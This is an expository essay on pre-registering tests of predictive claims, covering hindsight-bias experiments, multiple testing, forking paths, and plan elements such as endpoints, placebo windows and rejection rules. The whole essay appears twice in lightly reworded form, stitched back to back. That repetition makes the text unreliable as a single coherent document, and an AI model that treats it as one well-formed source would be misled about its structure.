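# Pre-registering tests of predictive claims: endpoints, controls, rejection rules and deviations

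## How hindsight distorts the judging of predictions, and what a registered plan fixes

Pre-registration means recording what a study will test, what it will measure and how it will analyse the results before anyone sees the outcomes, with a time stamp that other people can check. Medical researchers do this for drug trials and psychologists for experiments. Seismologists do something very similar with earthquake forecasts, mostly under other names. Pre-registration is needed whenever someone claims that a theory, a method or a person can predict something, because somebody later has to decide whether the prediction came true. People who already know the outcome judge this badly, usually without noticing.

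Part of the reason is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists had written more than 800 papers on it by 2012. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes three components, each of which can occur without the others: people misremember their forecasts, come to see the event as inevitable, and feel that they could have foreseen it.

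### The hindsight experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments with students in Israel and published them in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (reprinted in 2003). The students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. One group read the passage alone. Four other groups read it with a final sentence that reported one of the endings as fact, a different one for each group. The reported ending was false for three of these four groups.

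In Fischhoff's experiment, students who read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas without being told how it ended gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the figure rose from 21% to 38%. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four endings each, and in all 24 comparisons students rated an ending as more likely when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Being told of an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it, with the largest increases for the endings that had seemed least likely.

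Reading an ending also changed how relevant the students found the evidence. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read no ending scored that sentence 4.3, those who read of a British victory 5.8, and those who read of a Gurkha victory 4.1. Someone who judges a prediction after learning the result will likewise see different data as relevant to it.

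Fischhoff admitted that it was hard to say whether this was a mistake, because nobody knows the true probability of a British victory in 1814, and a person who hears how a war ended may properly learn something about such wars. So in a second experiment he gave 80 students the passages with endings and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened. They could hardly do it, and knowing the ending still raised its estimated probability by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than before. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students who had not read the endings had answered. They could not disregard the outcome either, and the increase was 8.7 points.

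Just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974, *I Knew It Would Happen*) asked people for the probabilities of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall the probabilities they had given. They remembered higher probabilities than they had given for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not. Their original forecasts were rather overconfident, since many events they had called nearly impossible took place. Yet almost none of the events they remembered calling nearly impossible had taken place. Scoring the forecasts as people remembered them would therefore have made these people look like better forecasters than they were.

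Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) ran three experiments on how hindsight affects people's judgments of research results. All participants read how a study was designed. One group learned the result, and the other considered the same result only as a possibility. Those who learned the result found it less surprising and thought a repeat of the study was more likely to produce it again. When the experimenters had people explain how the study could have come out the other way, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

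Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three repeats of the 1975 research. Chen and colleagues (2021) found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations with 890 participants. Pinto (2024) and Seda and colleagues (2025) did not find the effect, and Seda and colleagues, who had pre-registered their study, wrote of "low replicability". FORRT's entry *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one repeat of the 1977 research, in which Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect of 0.40 standard deviations with 608 participants.

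Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, also looked for hindsight bias about research results, with a pre-registered hypothesis, and found little of it among 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. All participants had to explain an alternative result before they rated their surprise, and Munnich and colleagues suggest that this may have removed the bias. That explanation would fit what Slovic and Fischhoff saw, but Munnich and colleagues reached it after seeing the data. Together, the studies make it likely that the bias is real, moderate in size and sensitive to how the experimenter asks the question.

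Fischhoff's later essay *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* reports that warning people about hindsight bias has little effect, and that even arguing against the inevitability of what happened seems inadequate. Fischhoff also advises going back to records from before the event, such as transcripts, diaries, or an investor's notes on stocks considered but not bought. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2023), Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found that people's memories of their estimates shifted even when they had learned only the values of other objects in the same domain, and that the same people made better estimates for new objects. If the bias is a side effect of learning, people can hardly turn it off at will, which would explain why warnings do so little.

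### Three routes to a false success

In these experiments, hindsight distorts judgment because people misremember what they expected. A forecaster recalls having been more confident than the notes show, or a committee recalls that it always regarded a certain result as the important one. A document dated before the result is known corrects most of these errors.

A forecaster with a perfect memory can still go wrong by choosing the analysis after seeing the data. Fischhoff's essay describes a toxicologist who is certain that a chemical harms the workers in a plant. The toxicologist compares exposed and unexposed workers for bladder cancer and finds no difference, then tries intestinal cancer, emphysema and dizziness, and finally gets a significant difference in skin cancer. It is harder to condemn an experimenter who gets no result, corrects a flaw in the procedure, gets no result again, corrects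 something else, and then obtains the expected effect. Each correction may have been sensible, but it remains unclear whether the statistical test should cover only the last sample or all of them.

A vague claim can seem confirmed even when people remember it accurately and don't search through the data for support, because it fits any result. The same essay cites the statistician Persi Diaconis on a performer, B.D., whose feats of extrasensory perception depended heavily on never saying beforehand what would count as a surprise, since some coincidence is far more likely than any particular one. Fischhoff also reproduces two charts from stock-market analysts, one showing how "resistance" to a price rise forms and the other how "support" for it forms. The charts are essentially the same until the last dramatic move. An analyst who can use either term can explain a rise or a fall equally well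 without having predicted either.

### The arithmetic of choice

The damage from data-dependent choice is easy to calculate in the simplest case. A test at the 5% level is one that declares success 5% of the time when there is no effect, so it correctly stays silent with probability 0.95. If the toxicologist tests k independent outcomes and the chemical is harmless, all k tests stay silent with probability 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

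1 − 0.95^k

which is 23% for five outcomes and 64% for twenty. It passes one half at fourteen. Real outcomes usually overlap (workers with emphysema are also more likely to be dizzy), and positive correlation of that kind lowers the figure, down to 5% if all the outcomes are really the same one.

When the number of tests, k, is known, a standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by k. With twenty outcomes, each must then pass at 0.25%, and the chance of any false success falls back to just below 5%. A reader of a paper about skin cancer can't apply the correction, because they don't know whether k was one or twenty. After a few months, the toxicologist may not know either.

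Researchers can choose how to collect and analyze their data as well as which outcome to report. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments in which no effect existed. The simulated researcher could report whichever of two measures gave a significant result, add participants if the first analysis found nothing, adjust for gender, or drop one of the experimental conditions. Combining these freedoms raised the false positive rate from a nominal 5% to above 50%. *False-Positive Psychology* states in its abstract that a researcher is in many cases more likely to find false evidence of an effect than to find correctly that there is none. The three also ran a real experiment and, using the same freedoms, obtained a significant result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made students about a year and a half younger.

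A result can mislead even when a researcher ran only one analysis, if the data influenced the choice of that analysis. Many researchers overlook this because they reported everything they ran. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken named the problem "the garden of forking paths", after the many defensible choices of data and analysis that could each have given a different result. If a study with no real effect were repeated many times, a 5% test should declare success in one repeat out of twenty. That rate applies to the whole procedure, including how the test is chosen, so it can exceed 5% when the choice depends on the data.

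Suppose a researcher gives a useless vitamin to men and women, plots the results, sees a larger difference among the women, thinks of a plausible biological reason for it, and runs a single test on the women. Had the difference been larger among the men, the researcher would have found a reason for that too and tested the men instead. Over many repeats, the larger of the two differences will be significant with probability 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%. That is about double the nominal 5% false-positive rate, even though the researcher runs only one test each time and never fishes for a significant result. With five subgroups the rate would be 23%, the same as if the researcher had run all five tests and hidden four. A Bonferroni-style correction isn't available, because the other tests were never run and are only what the researcher would have done with different data.

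### The parts of a plan

A registered plan prevents these distortions by fixing decisions before the results are known, and each part serves a different purpose. To illustrate the parts, suppose a farmer claims that an aching knee predicts rain, in a season when it rains on 40% of days.

The primary endpoint is the one outcome, with its measure and time point, that will decide the claim. Here it might be at least one millimetre of rain in the gauge of the nearest weather station within 24 hours of an ache that the farmer reports by text message. This removes most of the vagueness, including the loose time windows that make success by luck likely. If each day independently had a 40% chance of being wet, an alarm that counted as correct when it rained within three days would succeed by luck 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), and one that allowed a week would succeed 97% of the time. The endpoint also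 prevents anyone from choosing among outcomes afterwards, so a thunderstorm in the next county no longer counts. Anyone who has the plan can detect outcome switching, which means reporting a different primary endpoint from the registered one.

A placebo window is a period in which the claim implies no effect, and the researcher analyses it exactly like the real one. For the knee that is said to ache before rain, this could be the 24 hours that begin ten days after each ache, which is further ahead than anyone supposes the ache can predict. If rain is unusually common then too, the aches and the rain probably just occur in the same wet spell or season. Placebo windows also help guard against choosing an analysis to fit the data, because a method that finds success everywhere will find it there too. The plan has to include the dates of the placebo windows, or an analyst can pick ones that happened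 to be dry.

How many hits would be impressive depends on how many would be likely by chance. Suppose the farmer reports ten aches and it rains after seven. A null model describes what would happen by chance if the claim were false. The simplest one gives each ache a 40% chance of being followed by rain, independently of the others. Under that model, seven or more hits in ten happen about one time in eighteen. But wet days come in runs, and perhaps aches do too, so the model may understate how often chance alone would produce seven hits.

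A better control is a matched schedule, a set of comparison predictions equal to the real ones in number, length and coverage but made without the claimed signal. For example, one can shift the farmer's whole calendar of aches by a random number of days within the season, count the hits, and repeat this a thousand times. A claim that is vague or covers too many days then gains nothing from its breadth, because the comparison predictions are just as broad. This control is useful because people are poor at guessing what chance alone would produce. Fischhoff's essay describes Londoners who worked out elaborate theories of where German bombers were aiming during the Blitz, although the number of hits per small area almost perfectly followed the Poisson distribution, the pattern expected from bombs falling at random.

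A farmer who predicts rain from an aching knee can also see the clouds. Clouds are a confound, something other than the claimed signal that could produce the same result, and the plan should say how the researcher will handle them. One option is a negative control, an outcome or group in which the claimed effect cannot occur. For example, a neighbour with two sound knees could sit on the same porch and send alarms at the same rate. If the neighbour does as well as the farmer, the knee adds nothing to the forecast. Confounds would mislead even a researcher with no hindsight bias, so planning for them is partly just good design. Registering the plan before seeing the data also protects against data-dependent choice, where the researcher tries several adjustments, such as for humidity, barometric pressure or day of the week, and keeps the one that gives the preferred result.

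The rejection rule states which results will count against the claim. For example, the rule might say that the claim fails unless the farmer's hits exceed those of at least 95% of the shifted calendars. This is probably the part most often missing from a plan, and it protects most against misremembered expectations. After a failure, people recall that the test was only preliminary, or that the knee responds to humidity and rain was always a rough proxy for it. If the farmer has agreed to the rule in writing, these ideas may still be worth testing separately, but they do not change the result of this test.

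A stopping rule fixes when data collection ends, say after 60 aches or on the last day of October, whichever comes first. Without one, the researcher can check the results repeatedly and decide when to stop based on what they show. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data has about a 14% chance of at least one false success. With ten batches, the chance is about 19%.

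Such a rule protects against a researcher adding to the sample until the result is the one they want, which makes a false positive more likely. A large sample does not bias the results towards a false positive if the researcher fixes its size beforehand. This is sometimes misunderstood. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) open a look back at their 2011 paper with a passage from a 2012 journal article that cites that paper to defend a small sample, on the ground that an "unnecessarily large sample" could have biased the results towards a false positive.

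The last safeguard is the deviation log. A deviation is any difference between the registered plan and what the researcher did. Field work will produce some, such as when a storm blows over the gauge or the farmer goes into hospital for a week. The log records each change with its date, its reason, and whether the person who made it had already seen outcomes, which is most of what a reader needs to judge how much the change matters. The log makes data-dependent choices visible, though it does not prevent them, and it keeps people from misremembering the plan. It also distinguishes confirmatory analysis, which the researcher fixed before seeing the outcomes, from exploratory analysis, which the researcher chose afterwards.

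Names for this kind of test vary by field. An economist who pretends that a law took effect three years before it did calls this a placebo test or a falsification test, and an epidemiologist who checks for a drug's effect before anyone took the drug may speak of a negative control period. Seismologists compare a set of alarms with random alarms or a reference model. Weather forecasters compare their forecasts with climatology, the long-run average for the date, or persistence, the rule that tomorrow will be like today, though neither matches the real forecasts as strictly as the shifted calendars do. Someone looking for such work in an unfamiliar field will do better to search for the procedure, because the field may well not use any of these names.

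### Where to keep the plan

The easiest way to commit to a prediction is to save it in a dated file on one's own computer. This keeps the author from misremembering the prediction, but it helps other people much less, partly because file dates are easy to change. The author can address this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can later compute from the file to confirm that the text has not changed. A more serious problem is that nobody else knows how many files there are. Five yes-or-no events can turn out in 32 ways, so a person who privately writes a forecast for each and later shows only the correct one will appear to have a perfect record.

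A public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov for medical trials or the Open Science Framework for most kinds of research, independently records the date of a plan and lets outsiders count the plans that never led to a published result. But registries will generally accept a plan that names six "main" outcomes or says only that the researchers will use appropriate statistical methods. Such a plan does little to stop researchers from choosing an outcome or analysis after seeing the results. Somebody also has to compare the finished paper with the registered plan. If the data already existed, the time stamp cannot show that the researcher wrote the plan before looking at them.

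A registered report is a paper whose plan the journal's reviewers examine and accept before the results exist. If the endpoint is vague or the rejection rule is missing, the reviewers can object while the researchers can still fix the plan. The journal also promises to publish the results whatever they are, provided that the researchers follow the plan, which removes much of the motive to search for a success. Review takes months, so the format suits a laboratory experiment that can wait but not a forecaster who expects an earthquake within two weeks. A public entry with a precise endpoint, made before the event, is more useful to that forecaster than a perfect plan finished after it.

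### Whether the date of a prediction matters

All of this supposes that it makes a difference whether the prediction or the evidence came first. Some philosophers have denied it, and their argument is a good one. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis makes the evidence more probable than it would otherwise be. Bayes' theorem expresses this as

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

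where P(H|E) is the probability of the hypothesis H given the evidence E. No term in the formula stands for the day on which somebody thought of H. John Maynard Keynes took this view in 1921 and held that the special merit of prediction was imaginary. The history of physics seems to bear it out. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity yielded the missing amount, about 43 arcseconds per century, and hardly anyone thinks less of the theory because the number was old.

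Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), concede much of this. They reply that data contain noise as well as pattern, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit both. It then does badly on new data, where the noise is different. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points on a graph that have different horizontal positions, but it will usually miss an eleventh by a wide margin. Fischhoff's essay, which makes the same point about historians and stock-pickers, compares such a theory to a suit tailored to one man in one pose.

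A model usually fits the data used to build it better than it will fit new data, and statisticians can estimate the difference. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion estimates how well a fitted model will do on new data of the same kind by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the old data and subtracting k, the number of parameters the modeller adjusted. An extra parameter therefore improves the score only if it raises that logarithm by more than one.

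Suppose one scientist builds a theory to fit all the available data, while another builds a theory on half the data and correctly predicts the rest. If we know that both properly penalized their theories for complexity, we have no reason to prefer the predictor. We may even prefer the scientist who used all the data, since a larger sample gives better estimates. Usually we don't know this, so the successful prediction is evidence that the predictor didn't overfit, because an overfitted theory would probably have missed. On this account, timing matters only as a sign of whether the theorist had room to adjust the theory to the data. Einstein had no constant he could adjust to fit Mercury's orbit, so the measurement counted fully as evidence for his theory even though it was already known.

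A philosopher who sides with Keynes might accept that reply as far as it goes, but object that it makes pre-registration something only badly informed people need.

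## How hindsight distorts the judging of predictions, and what a registered plan fixes

Pre-registration means recording what researchers will test and measure, and how they will analyse the results, before anyone sees the outcomes, with a time stamp that other people can check. Medical researchers do this for drug trials and psychologists for experiments. Seismologists do something very similar with earthquake forecasts, mostly under other names. Pre-registration is needed whenever someone claims that a theory, a method or a person can predict something, because somebody later has to decide whether the prediction came true. People who already know the outcome often make that decision badly, usually without noticing.

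Part of the reason is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to judge it more foreseeable than it was. Psychologists had written more than 800 papers on it by 2012. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes several components that can occur independently: people misremember their forecasts, come to see the event as inevitable, and feel that they knew it all along.

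### The hindsight experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight with students in Israel and published them in 1975 in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003 reprint). The students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an added final sentence that stated one of the outcomes as fact, a different one for each group. Only one outcome had really happened, so three of these four groups were given false information.

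Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The average for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% when students read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment with four endings each, and in all 24 comparisons students rated an ending as more likely when it was reported to have happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The report roughly doubled the odds students gave an ending, and the endings that had seemed least likely tended to gain the most.

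The ending that students read also affected how relevant they found the evidence. One sentence in the passage said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students rated that sentence's relevance 4.3 if they had read no ending, 5.8 if they had read of a British victory, and 4.1 if they had read of a Gurkha victory. Someone who judges a prediction after learning the result will likewise have a different view of which data bear on it.

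Fischhoff admitted that one could not easily call this a mistake, since nobody knows the true probability of a British victory in 1814, and a person who hears how a war ended may properly learn something about such wars. So in a second experiment he gave 80 students the passages with endings and asked them to answer as if they did not know what had happened. They could hardly do it. Knowing the ending still raised its estimated probability by 9.2 points, which was not significantly less than in the first experiment. A third experiment asked students to guess how others, who had not read the endings, had answered, and the increase was 8.7 points.

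The most direct evidence about forecasters comes from a study of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Just before the trips, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people for the probabilities of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974). Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Too many of the events they had called nearly impossible took place, but almost none of the events they remembered calling nearly impossible did. Scoring the remembered probabilities would therefore have made these people look like better forecasters than they were.

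Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) ran three experiments on how people judge research results. Participants read the design of a study, then either learned its result or considered the same result as a possibility. Those who learned the result found it less surprising and thought a repeat of the study was more likely to produce it again. This bias shrank but did not disappear when participants had to explain how the study could have come out the other way.

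Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed success. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three repeats of the 1975 research. Chen and colleagues found the effect in 2021 with 890 participants, at a moderate size of 0.60 standard deviations. Neither Pinto in 2024 nor Seda and colleagues in 2025 found it. Seda and colleagues had pre-registered their study and wrote of "low replicability". For the 1977 research, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one repeat, in which Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect of 0.40 standard deviations with 608 participants.

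Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023), in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, also looked for hindsight bias about research results, with a pre-registered hypothesis, and found little of it among 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. All participants had to explain an alternative result before they rated their surprise, and the researchers suggest that this may have removed the bias. That would fit what Slovic and Fischhoff saw, but the researchers reached this explanation after seeing the data. Together, the studies make it likely that the bias is real, moderate in size and sensitive to how the experimenter asks the question.

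Warning people about hindsight bias has little effect, Fischhoff reports in the later essay *For Those Condemned to Study the Past*, and even arguing against the inevitability of what happened seems inadequate. Fischhoff also recommends going back to records from before the event, such as transcripts, diaries, or the notebook in which an investor listed the stocks under consideration before choosing one. In *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (2023), Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur found that the bias appeared even when people had learned only the values of other objects in the same domain, and that it went together with better estimates for new objects. This suggests that hindsight bias may be a side effect of learning, which would explain why people can't avoid it by willpower.

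### Three routes to a false success

In these experiments, hindsight distorts judgment by making people misremember what they expected. For example, a forecaster remembers being more confident than the notes show, or a committee remembers always having regarded a certain result as the important one. A dated record of the original expectations corrects most of these errors.

A forecaster with a perfect memory can still go wrong by choosing the analysis after seeing the data. Fischhoff's essay describes a toxicologist who is certain that a chemical harms the workers in a plant. The toxicologist compares exposed and unexposed workers for bladder cancer and finds no difference, then tries intestinal cancer, emphysema and dizziness, and finally gets a significant difference in skin cancer. In a milder case, which is harder to condemn, an experimenter gets no result, corrects a flaw in the procedure,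 gets no result again, corrects something else, and at last obtains the expected effect. Each correction may have been sensible, but it is unclear whether the statistical test should cover only the last sample or all of them.

A vague claim can seem correct even if people remember it accurately and don't search the data for support, because it fits any result. The same essay cites the statistician Persi Diaconis on B.D., a performer whose feats of extrasensory perception owed much to never saying beforehand what would count as a surprise. This helped because some coincidence is far more likely than any particular one. Fischhoff also reproduces two charts from stock-market analysts, one showing how "resistance" to a price rise forms and the other how "support" for it forms. The charts are essentially the same until the last dramatic move, so an analyst who can use either term can explain a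 rise or a fall equally well without having predicted either.

### The arithmetic of choice

The damage from data-dependent choice is easy to calculate in the simplest case. A test at the 5% level is one that declares success 5% of the time when there is no effect, so it correctly stays silent with probability 0.95. If the toxicologist tests k independent outcomes and the chemical is harmless, all k tests stay silent with probability 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false success is therefore

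1 − 0.95^k

which is 23% for five outcomes and 64% for twenty. It passes one half at fourteen. Real outcomes usually overlap (workers with emphysema are also more likely to be dizzy), and overlap of that kind lowers the figure, down to 5% if all the outcomes are really the same one.

The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy when the number of tests, k, is known, divides the 5% threshold by k. With twenty outcomes, each must then pass at 0.25%, and the chance of any false success falls back to just below 5%. But a reader who sees a paper about skin cancer can't apply the correction without knowing whether k was one or twenty, which the paper doesn't reveal, and after a few months the toxicologist may not know either.

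Researchers can choose more than which outcome to report. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments in which no effect existed. They let the simulated researcher make a few ordinary choices, which were to report whichever of two measures worked, add participants after a disappointing look at the data, adjust for gender, and drop one of the experimental conditions. When these choices were combined, the false-positive rate, nominally 5%, exceeded 50%. They conclude in the abstract that, in many cases, a researcher is more likely to find false evidence of an effect than to find correctly that there is none. They also used the same freedoms in a real experiment and found a statistically significant result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made students about a year and a half younger.

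Many researchers assume this problem does not affect them because they ran only one analysis and reported it. In 2013, the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken answered them with the phrase "the garden of forking paths", their name for the many defensible choices of data and analysis that could each have given a different result. These choices mislead even when the researcher runs only one analysis. If a study with no effect present were repeated many times, a 5% test would declare success in one repeat out of twenty. That rate applies to the whole procedure, which includes choosing the test when the data help to choose it, so the false positive rate can exceed 5%.

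Suppose a researcher gives a useless vitamin to men and women, plots the results, and sees a larger apparent effect in the women. The researcher thinks of a decent biological reason for it and runs a single test, on the women. If the effect had looked larger in the men, the researcher would have found a reason for that and tested the men instead. The chance that the larger of the two effects is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%. This nearly doubles the false-positive rate, even though the researcher never knowingly searched for a significant result. With five subgroups the rate would be 23%, the same as if the researcher had run all five tests and hidden four. Bonferroni's correction is little use here, because the researcher ran only one test and the others are ones they would have run if the data had looked different.

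### The parts of a plan

A registered plan blocks these routes by fixing decisions before the results are known, and each part serves a different purpose. A farmer's claim that an aching knee predicts rain, in a season when it rains on 40% of days, can illustrate all of them.

The primary endpoint is the one outcome, with its measure and time point, that will decide the claim. Here it might be at least one millimetre of rain in the gauge of the nearest weather station within 24 hours of an ache that the farmer reports by text message. This removes most of the vagueness, including any doubt about how long to wait for rain. If each day had an independent 40% chance of rain, an alarm would be correct by luck 78% of the time with a three-day window (1 − 0.6³) and 97% of the time with a week. Fixing the endpoint also prevents people from choosing among outcomes afterwards, so a thunderstorm in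 the next county no longer counts. Anyone who has the plan can detect outcome switching, which means reporting a different primary endpoint from the registered one.

A placebo window is a period in which the claim implies no effect, and the researcher analyses it exactly like the real one. If the claim is that knee aches predict rain, the placebo window could be the 24 hours that begin ten days after each ache, since nobody supposes that aches predict rain that far ahead. If rain is unusually common then too, the aches and the rain are probably both just more common in the wetter part of the season. Placebo windows guard against data-dependent choices of method, because a method that produces successes everywhere will produce them there too. The plan has to include the windows' dates, or an analyst can pick placebo windows that happened to be dry.

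Suppose the farmer reports ten knee aches and rain follows seven of them. Judging whether that is impressive requires a null model, which describes what would happen by chance if the claim were false. The simplest one gives each ache an independent 40% chance of being followed by rain. Under that model, ten aches produce seven or more hits about one time in eighteen. But wet days come in runs, and perhaps aches do too. If so, chance would produce seven or more hits more often than this model predicts.

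A better comparison is a matched schedule, which is a set of predictions equal to the real ones in number, length and coverage but made without the claimed signal. For example, one can shift the farmer's whole calendar of aches by a random number of days within the season, count the hits, and repeat this many times. A claim then gains no advantage from being vague or covering many days, because the comparison predictions are just as broad. This comparison is needed because people are poor at guessing what chance alone would produce. Fischhoff's essay gives the example of Londoners who worked out elaborate theories of where German bombers were aiming during the Blitz, although the number of hits per small area almost perfectly followed the Poisson distribution, the pattern expected from bombs falling at random.

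The farmer can also see the sky, so clouds are a confound, something other than the claimed signal that could produce the same result. The plan should say how the researcher will handle them. One answer is a negative control, an outcome or group in which the claimed effect cannot occur. For example, a neighbour with two healthy knees could sit on the same porch and send alarms at the same rate. If the neighbour does as well as the farmer, there is no reason to credit the knee. Confounds would mislead even a researcher immune to hindsight, so planning for them is partly just good design. Registering the plan early also protects against data-dependent choice, because the researcher can no longer try several adjustments, such as for humidity, barometric pressure or the day of the week, and keep the one that gives the preferred result.

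The rejection rule specifies which results will count against the claim. For instance, the claim fails unless the farmer's hits exceed those of at least 95% of the shifted calendars. This rule is the main defence against misremembered expectations. After a failure, people remember the test as only preliminary, or remember that the knee responds to humidity and rain was always a rough stand-in for it. If the farmer has agreed to the rule in writing, neither explanation changes the result, though the humidity idea may still be interesting to test separately.

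A stopping rule fixes when data collection ends, say after 60 aches or on the last day of October, whichever comes first. Without one, the researcher can check the results repeatedly and let them influence when to stop. Someone who tests at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of data has about a 14% chance of at least one false success, and with ten batches the chance is about 19%.

Some researchers misunderstand what such a rule protects against. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) open a look back at their 2011 paper with a passage from a 2012 journal article. The article cites the 2011 paper to defend a small sample, arguing that an "unnecessarily large sample" could have biased the results towards a false positive. A large sample does not cause this bias if the researcher fixes its size beforehand. The bias arises when the researcher keeps adding data until the result is the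 one they want.

The last item is the deviation log, which records any difference between the registered plan and what the researcher did. Field work will involve some deviations, such as when a gauge blows over in a storm or the farmer goes into hospital for a week. For each change, the log gives the date, the reason, and whether the person who made it had already seen outcomes, which is most of what a reader needs to judge how much the change matters. The log makes data-dependent choices visible, though it doesn't prevent them, and it keeps people from misremembering the plan. It also separates confirmatory analysis, which the researcher fixed before seeing the outcomes, from exploratory analysis, which the researcher chose afterwards.

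These names are not universal. An economist who pretends that a law took effect three years before it did calls this a placebo test or falsification test, and an epidemiologist who checks for a drug's effect before anyone took it may call that time a negative control period. Seismologists compare a set of alarms with random alarms or a reference model. Weather forecasters use climatology, the long-run average for the date, or persistence, the rule that tomorrow will be like today, though neither matches the real forecasts as strictly as the shifted calendars do. In an unfamiliar field, it is better to search for the procedure, because these names may well be missing.

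### Where to keep the plan

The easiest way to commit to a prediction is to save it in a dated file on one's own computer. This keeps the author from misremembering it, but helps other people much less, partly because file dates are easy to change. The author can get round that by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can later compute from the file to confirm that the text is the same. A worse problem is that nobody else knows how many files there are. Five yes-or-no events can turn out in 32 ways, so a person who privately writes a forecast for each can later produce only the correct one and appear to have a perfect record.

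A public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov for medical trials or the Open Science Framework for most kinds of research, has a third party record the plan's date and lets outsiders look for plans that never led to a published result. But a plan that names six "main" outcomes, or says only that the researchers will use appropriate statistical methods, does very little to stop them from choosing an outcome or analysis after seeing the results. Somebody also has to compare the finished paper with the registered plan. If the data already exist, the time stamp shows when the researcher filed the plan, but not whether they had already looked at the data.

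A registered report is a paper whose plan the journal's reviewers examine and accept before the results exist. The reviewers can object to a vague endpoint or a missing rejection rule while there is still time to change the plan. The journal also agrees to publish the results whatever they are, provided that the researchers follow the plan, which removes much of the motive to search for a success. Review can take months, so the format suits a laboratory experiment that can wait, but not a forecast of an earthquake within the next two weeks. A forecaster with so little time is better off making a public entry with a precise endpoint.

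### Whether the date of a prediction matters

All of this supposes that it makes a difference whether the prediction or the evidence came first. Some philosophers have denied it, and their argument is a good one. Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that the hypothesis makes the evidence more probable than it would otherwise be. Bayes' theorem expresses this as

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

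where P(H|E) is the probability of the hypothesis H given the evidence E. No term in the formula stands for the day on which somebody thought of H. John Maynard Keynes took this view in 1921 and held that the special merit of prediction was imaginary. The history of physics seems to bear it out. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. In 1915 Einstein's general relativity yielded the missing amount, about 43 arcseconds per century, and hardly anyone thinks less of the theory because the anomaly was old.

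Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), concede a large part of this. Their reply begins with the fact that data contain noise as well as pattern. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit both, and then it does badly on new data, where the noise is different. For example, a polynomial with ten coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points at different horizontal positions on a graph, but it will often miss the eleventh by a wide margin. Fischhoff's essay makes the same point about historians and stock-pickers, and compares such a theory to a suit that fits one man in one pose.

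Statisticians can correct for how much fitting a model to known data exaggerates its predictive accuracy. Hirotugu Akaike's criterion estimates how well a fitted model will predict new data of the same kind by taking the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the old data and subtracting the number of parameters the modeller adjusted. An extra parameter improves the estimate only if it raises that logarithm by more than one.

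Suppose one scientist builds a theory to fit all the available data, and another builds a theory on half of the data and correctly predicts the rest. If we know that both properly penalized complexity, we have no reason to prefer the predictor, and we may prefer the scientist who used all the data, since a larger sample gives better estimates. Usually we don't know this, so the successful prediction is some evidence that the predictor didn't overfit, because an overfitted theory would probably have missed. On this account, timing matters only as a sign of how much room the theorist had to adjust the theory to the data. Einstein had no constant he could set to make Mercury's orbit come out right, so the anomaly could count in full even though it was already known.

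The philosopher Deborah Mayo's notion of severity supports much the same conclusion by a different argument. A test's severity is the probability that it would have exposed the claim if the claim were false. An analyst who would have found a success in almost any data has run a test with almost no severity, regardless of when the plan was registered.

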